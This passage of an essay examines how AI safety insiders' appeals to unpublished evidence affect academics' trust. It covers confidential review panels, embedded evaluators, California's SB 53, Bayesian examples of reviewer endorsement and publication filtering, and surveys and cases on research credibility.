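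The last objection is that the panel could leak material or fall under the labs' influence. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that there are few qualified reviewers and that some of them have ties to the labs. They propose a panel of five to seven members, drawn from unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, who would serve fixed three-year terms. Members would have to stand aside from any paper whose authors they had worked with in the past five years, and the conference would log who saw what. These rules would reduce the risk of influence but shrink the pool of reviewers further. The pilot would handle at most five papers a year.

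Outside checks are rare in published alignment research too. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found that nine of the ten papers it examined discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was small enough that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers. *Epistemic Norms* also proposes a four-level scale of disclosure and a procedure for deciding whether something is an infohazard. The procedure would help honest insiders most, because the holder of a secret would no longer be the only judge of how dangerous it is.

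### Permanent access and legal duties

Someone who works inside a company for months can ask about tests that a reviewer of its report would not see because the company left them out. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match this. With this kind of access, METR exposed the gap between the public and private risk reports during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

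However, METR was there by invitation, which a company can withdraw when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. A pledge would be worth much more if the company published the terms in advance, including who chooses the evaluator, what the company may redact, and whether it must announce ending the arrangement. An evaluator who can say "they stopped answering my questions in March" gives outsiders useful information even if everything else is confidential.

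Laws can make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state on models that companies use internally. It also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe the kind of material they removed and why. This works a little like a commitment, because the state could later compare what a company published with what it knew.

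The same law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An official claim that a model passed its safety tests is therefore somewhat better evidence than it used to be, because a company can be fined for lying. It is less clear how the rule applies to a statement that is true but uninformative, like Anthropic's public remark about how much AI had sped up its research. An employee's forum comment, posted in his own name, may well fall outside the rule.

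### Why arguments are harder to vouch for

A reviewer of an experiment mostly has to answer factual questions, such as whether the lab ran the test, how many times it ran it, and whether it left any runs out. A competent reviewer with full access should usually get these right, and a second reviewer should usually agree. A reviewer of an argument, however, has to decide whether the argument is any good, which is what the insider and the critic already disagree about.

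In the earlier example, the professor's belief in the disputed claim was 46% after he heard from the employee, and he gave the hidden test a 37% chance of being strong. Seeing the data would move his belief to 90% if the test was strong and 20% if it was weak. Suppose a reviewer calls a strong test strong 95% of the time and a weak test strong 5% of the time. If she says the test is strong, the professor should be about 92% sure that it is. His belief in the claim then rises to 84%, close to the 90% he would reach if he saw the data himself.

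Now suppose the employee had been hiding an argument that was just as likely to be strong. Able people often disagree about arguments, so perhaps the reviewer would call a strong one strong 70% of the time and a weak one strong 40% of the time. Her endorsement would raise the professor's confidence that the argument is strong only to about 55%. These percentages are made up, but an endorsement is always worth less when the reviewer is worse at telling good material from bad.

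The professor also has to trust the reviewer. People who know enough to judge an argument about AI risk have usually taken a side. If the reviewer has worked with MIRI for years, a sceptic will give her approval no more weight than any other colleague's. If she has spent years mocking the idea of AI risk, MIRI won't show her anything it considers dangerous. When someone on Taylor's thread doubted that generally trusted judges exist, Taylor agreed that nobody is trusted by everyone, but thought two particular people could often find someone they both trust. Such a reviewer could settle the dispute between the professor and the employee, but her approval would be of little use to readers who have never heard of her.

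One way to check an unpublished claim is to let the critic choose a reviewer from the people the insider considers safe to tell. If a sceptical reviewer is persuaded, that is much stronger evidence than an endorsement from a friend. Open Philanthropy's own people heard about logical induction in confidence, which was a milder version of this test. They still wanted a write-up, which suggests that a private briefing can settle little even when the listeners are capable and well disposed.

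### Choosing a check

These methods also affect what outsiders can infer from silence. In the simple disclosure model, holders who would lose 0.4 by publishing withhold evidence with an average quality of 0.4. If a confidential review would convince outsiders just as well and lose them only 0.1, the average quality of the evidence still withheld falls to 0.1. An insider who could easily arrange such a review but declines should therefore expect people to believe him less. The same inference would be unfair to an employee whose company won't allow the review.

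The most demanding check is rarely necessary. A claim made in a forum argument needs much less checking than one that informs a decision to release a model. The reason for secrecy usually determines which methods will work.

| What the insider is withholding | Cheapest adequate check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An argument nobody has written down | A paragraph listing the premises | Whether the full version holds up |
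| Unfinished research | Two probabilities, with and without the private work | Almost everything, so it should not be used to rebut a critic |
| Private reasons for a forecast | Two probabilities and a salted commitment with an opening date | Whether the reasons are good |
| A result due for publication within months | A salted commitment with a deadline | Whether the result is correct, until others can test it |
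| A commercially sensitive test result | A description of the test, confirmed by one independent reviewer who sees the data | Whatever the company did not show the reviewer |
| A safety result used to justify releasing a model | Several independent reviewers with lasting access and the right to publish their disagreements | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| An argument too dangerous to publish | Publication of the harmless steps, and a reviewer chosen by the critic for the rest | Whether the reviewer judged it correctly |

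## What these appeals do to academics' trust

Even when appeals to unpublished work are true, an academic who has heard several and never seen one checked may begin to doubt the papers that alignment researchers do publish, or stop reading them.

Researchers have not directly measured how these appeals affect academics' trust in the field. To do so, they would have to show two similar groups of academics the same criticism, give one group a reply based on public evidence and the other a reply based on private evidence, and then ask both how much they trusted the field. Existing studies cover the culture of the AI safety community, AI researchers' opinions of companies, and what makes scientists believe a paper. These studies are indirect evidence at best, and the rest is anecdote, much of it from people with a stake in the argument.

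### What makes researchers believe a paper

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists as communalism, universalism, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Communalism means sharing findings openly, and universalism means judging a claim by its method rather than by the authority of the person making it. An appeal to unpublished work goes against both. A professor who refuses to accept one may be applying the same rule he applies to everybody, without suspecting the insider of dishonesty.

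Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked 3,759 researchers about preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They listed 19 kinds of information a website could show beside a preprint and asked how important each would be for judging its credibility. A majority rated each of eight kinds very or extremely important. Seven of these were about openness, such as links to the data, or independent checks, such as whether another group could reproduce the findings, and the eighth was conflicts of interest. Respondents cared less about who the authors were, and a majority gave little or no importance to anonymous comments and simple endorsements.

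An employee who says "we've tested this internally" offers only his position at the lab and perhaps his colleagues' agreement. That is close to the kind of endorsement these researchers valued least, and it includes none of the things they valued most.

The survey is only indirect evidence about AI. About 35% of the respondents were social scientists, most of them psychologists, and only 11% worked in the physical sciences and mathematics. This may not matter much, since ratings varied far more between kinds of information than between disciplines. A bigger problem is that the respondents were volunteers, recruited through social media, mailing lists and pop-up windows, and 70% favoured preprints. These respondents tended to care more about openness, while sceptics cared more about authors and journals. Soderberg and colleagues also warned that researchers may have described how they think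 they should judge a paper rather than how they do.

### Trust in companies

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted the researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 of them, about 17%, responded. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

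Facebook's low score suggests that openness alone does not earn academics' trust. Its AI laboratory published a great deal and gave away PyTorch, a software library that academics used every day. The respondents were presumably judging the company's conduct in general. The survey also found strong support for reviewing papers for possible harms before publication, so these researchers did not think that all research must be published immediately.

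The answers are also seven years old, and date from before ChatGPT and most of the secrecy that critics now complain about.

### Google's breast cancer study

In *Nature*, academics objected at length to a company withholding material, and the company's researchers replied. The dispute was about medical AI, not alignment.

In January 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported that an AI system for reading mammograms had outperformed all six radiologists in one of its tests. The team did not release its training code, because the code depended heavily on Google's internal tools, infrastructure and hardware. It said its written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software.

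That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that the missing code and details undermined the study's scientific value, though they agreed that the system had great potential. The written description left out settings that affect how a model learns. They pointed to public platforms where researchers already share complicated software. If the patient data could not be released, they wanted at least some way for qualified independent investigators to see it and verify the analysis. Ioannidis, a co-author, had made a similar complaint about Theranos five years earlier.

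The Google team replied in the same issue. It published an addendum with more detail about the training but would not release the whole system. The team wrote that regulators treat such software as a medical device and that people might misuse a device released without oversight. It also mentioned unsettled questions of legal liability, the need for medical innovation to pay for itself, and evidence that a model's parameters can expose information about its training data.

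The team's reasons changed between January and October. In January it cited complicated internal software, and by October it cited danger, liability and money. These reasons could all be true, because the first was about the training code and the later ones were mostly about the finished model. The team would have avoided readers' suspicion by giving all of them at the start.

The critics got some of the missing details after nine months, which is more than most people get when they challenge an appeal on a forum. They did not get the code, and Haibe-Kains was not persuaded. He told MIT Technology Review that the paper was more of an advertisement for a technology, and that other researchers could do little with it. This is one academic's reaction, but he was responding to a peer-reviewed paper that described its methods at length, and he would probably not have thought better of a one-sentence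 claim from an employee.

### Forums and personal networks

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people who worry about advanced AI form and spread their beliefs by examining web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups included effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Recruitment and research in the community support each other. In the paper's opening illustration, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, goes to work on language models at a technology company, and keeps up with safety research through papers posted on the same forums.

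Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the community was tight-knit and well placed to have influence. Someone once asked her whether its members disclose their funding and connections, as researchers paid by the tobacco industry have to. She answered that the culture was the opposite, and that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

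Conflicts of interest were among the things Soderberg's respondents most wanted to know about. Hiding a connection is different from hiding a result, but an academic who discovers a hidden connection may wonder what else was omitted.

The study's origins are a reason for some caution. It appeared in a special issue about power in AI, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. A study of insularity would have been more convincing if somebody from the community it describes had reviewed it. Ahmed and colleagues also described how insiders work, and did not measure what other academics think of them.

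Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives examples of how much reputation counts. Researchers who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective site for technical discussion, must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, who had recently been choosing people for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the field, so Transformer had no obvious motive to exaggerate the field's faults.

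People who are used to being believed within a group like this may not realise that their word is weak evidence to a professor who has never met them.

### How trust could be lost

An academic may need weeks to write a careful criticism of an alignment claim, but an insider can end the discussion in one sentence by mentioning private results. After this happens twice, the academic has good reason to work on subjects where people answer his objections. The critics with the most other work to do will probably leave first, and insiders may then take their silence for agreement.

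Both sides lose something when researchers work apart from academics. Transformer reports complaints from academics who study language processing about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. They say the newcomers don't engage seriously with academic conferences and so keep reinventing existing methods. These complaints are anecdotal, and none of the academics blames the separation on appeals to unpublished work.

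Students are a different case, because they may never have encountered such an appeal. A doctoral student needs open problems and earlier papers to build on, and a research programme that keeps its best results private can appear to offer neither. This was a drawback of MIRI's policy, which it adopted when it no longer considered outreach its strength. The concern is weaker for AI safety as a whole. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched the mostly peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023 and found 383 relevant papers. However, the search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and the largest group of papers was about coping with noisy data and outliers. A student who wanted to work on MIRI's questions would have found little help in them.

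Students have not been put off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Newcomers also have plenty of published lab work to build on. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the dominant alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, appeared at or around the NeurIPS conference.

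Appeals to unpublished work could also make academics discount a lab's public papers. When the lab employee tells the professor that internal tests contradict him, the professor learns that the lab has results it does not release. He then has to ask how the lab chose which results to release.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances rather than rigour. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to begin, since nobody wants to put months into work that may not be cleared. A former researcher there said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

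A filter like this weakens even an honest paper. Suppose a study of a safety method comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the method works and 0.3 if it does not. A favourable paper has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and would raise a reader's belief in the method from 30% to 50%. Now suppose the company clears 90% of favourable studies and only 30% of unfavourable ones, and keeps running studies until it clears one. The published study will be favourable with probability 0.88 if the method works and 0.56 if it does not. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and a favourable paper raises the reader's belief only to 40%, half the original increase, though the researchers may have done nothing wrong.

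As with the company-sponsored drug reports, an unfavourable paper from a company that filters its publications becomes more persuasive. A reviewer who knows about the filter should therefore discount the company's favourable results, but not everything it publishes. He has no reason to discount a university group that releases its data, though a busy reviewer who has become suspicious of the whole field may do so anyway. Whether reviewers behave like this is unknown, and the evidence for the filter comes from a few people at one company.

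### Other reasons for academics' doubts

Most academics had stayed away while MIRI was still trying to reach them, which counts against the idea that secrecy drove them away. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by work that MIRI had shown them in full. When Soares announced the nondisclosure policy in 2018, he was already complaining that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, which MIRI had published.

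Academic interest in AI safety has risen sharply since about 2022, when, according to Transformer, the frontier labs tightened control over what their staff could publish. But ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything about AI, so academic interest in safety might have risen even more without the secrecy. Large numbers of students can also take up a subject without trusting the companies that dominate it.

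Much of what put academics off was public. Some had seen the arguments and thought they were bad or badly put. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who works on safety, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some established researchers read the claims on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, and decided that its members were very confident about things they did not understand.

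Others had not come across the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being shut down. The idea has been public for well over a decade and is central to the case for worrying about advanced AI. The experts who were least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. The survey was small and can't show which came first, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. But experts who did not know the published arguments could not have been reacting to the withholding of unpublished ones.

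Peer-reviewed papers are also scarce, often for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In 2023 Krueger wrote that safety researchers outside universities usually told him they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and nobody wanted to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". None of these reasons involves dangerous ideas or trade secrets. But an academic who finds no paper can't tell whether researchers are hiding the work or never wrote it up, and so may blame secrecy when they were only in a hurry.

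Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety so closely to human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may make people who doubt the danger resist safety measures. They reviewed papers and did not survey researchers, so this is a plausible suggestion rather than a finding.

The philosopher Dung raises a further objection in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. He argues that alignment research depends heavily on value judgements and that researchers handle the influence of those judgements badly. He wants researchers to state their values openly and accept scrutiny from outside the field. Publishing every experiment would not remove this objection, but outsiders need to see the work to scrutinise it.

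People who have left the field could say whether hidden evidence was part of why they left. Émile P. Torres, a postdoctoral researcher at Case Western Reserve University, spent ten years in what Torres now calls the TESCREAL movement, a label for effective altruism and several related ideologies, and worked extensively on AI safety there. Torres has since turned to AI ethics and become one of the movement's harshest critics. Torres complained to Hendrix that the movement's picture of a good future came almost entirely from white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley and left out most of humanity, an objection that a lab could not answer by opening all its records.
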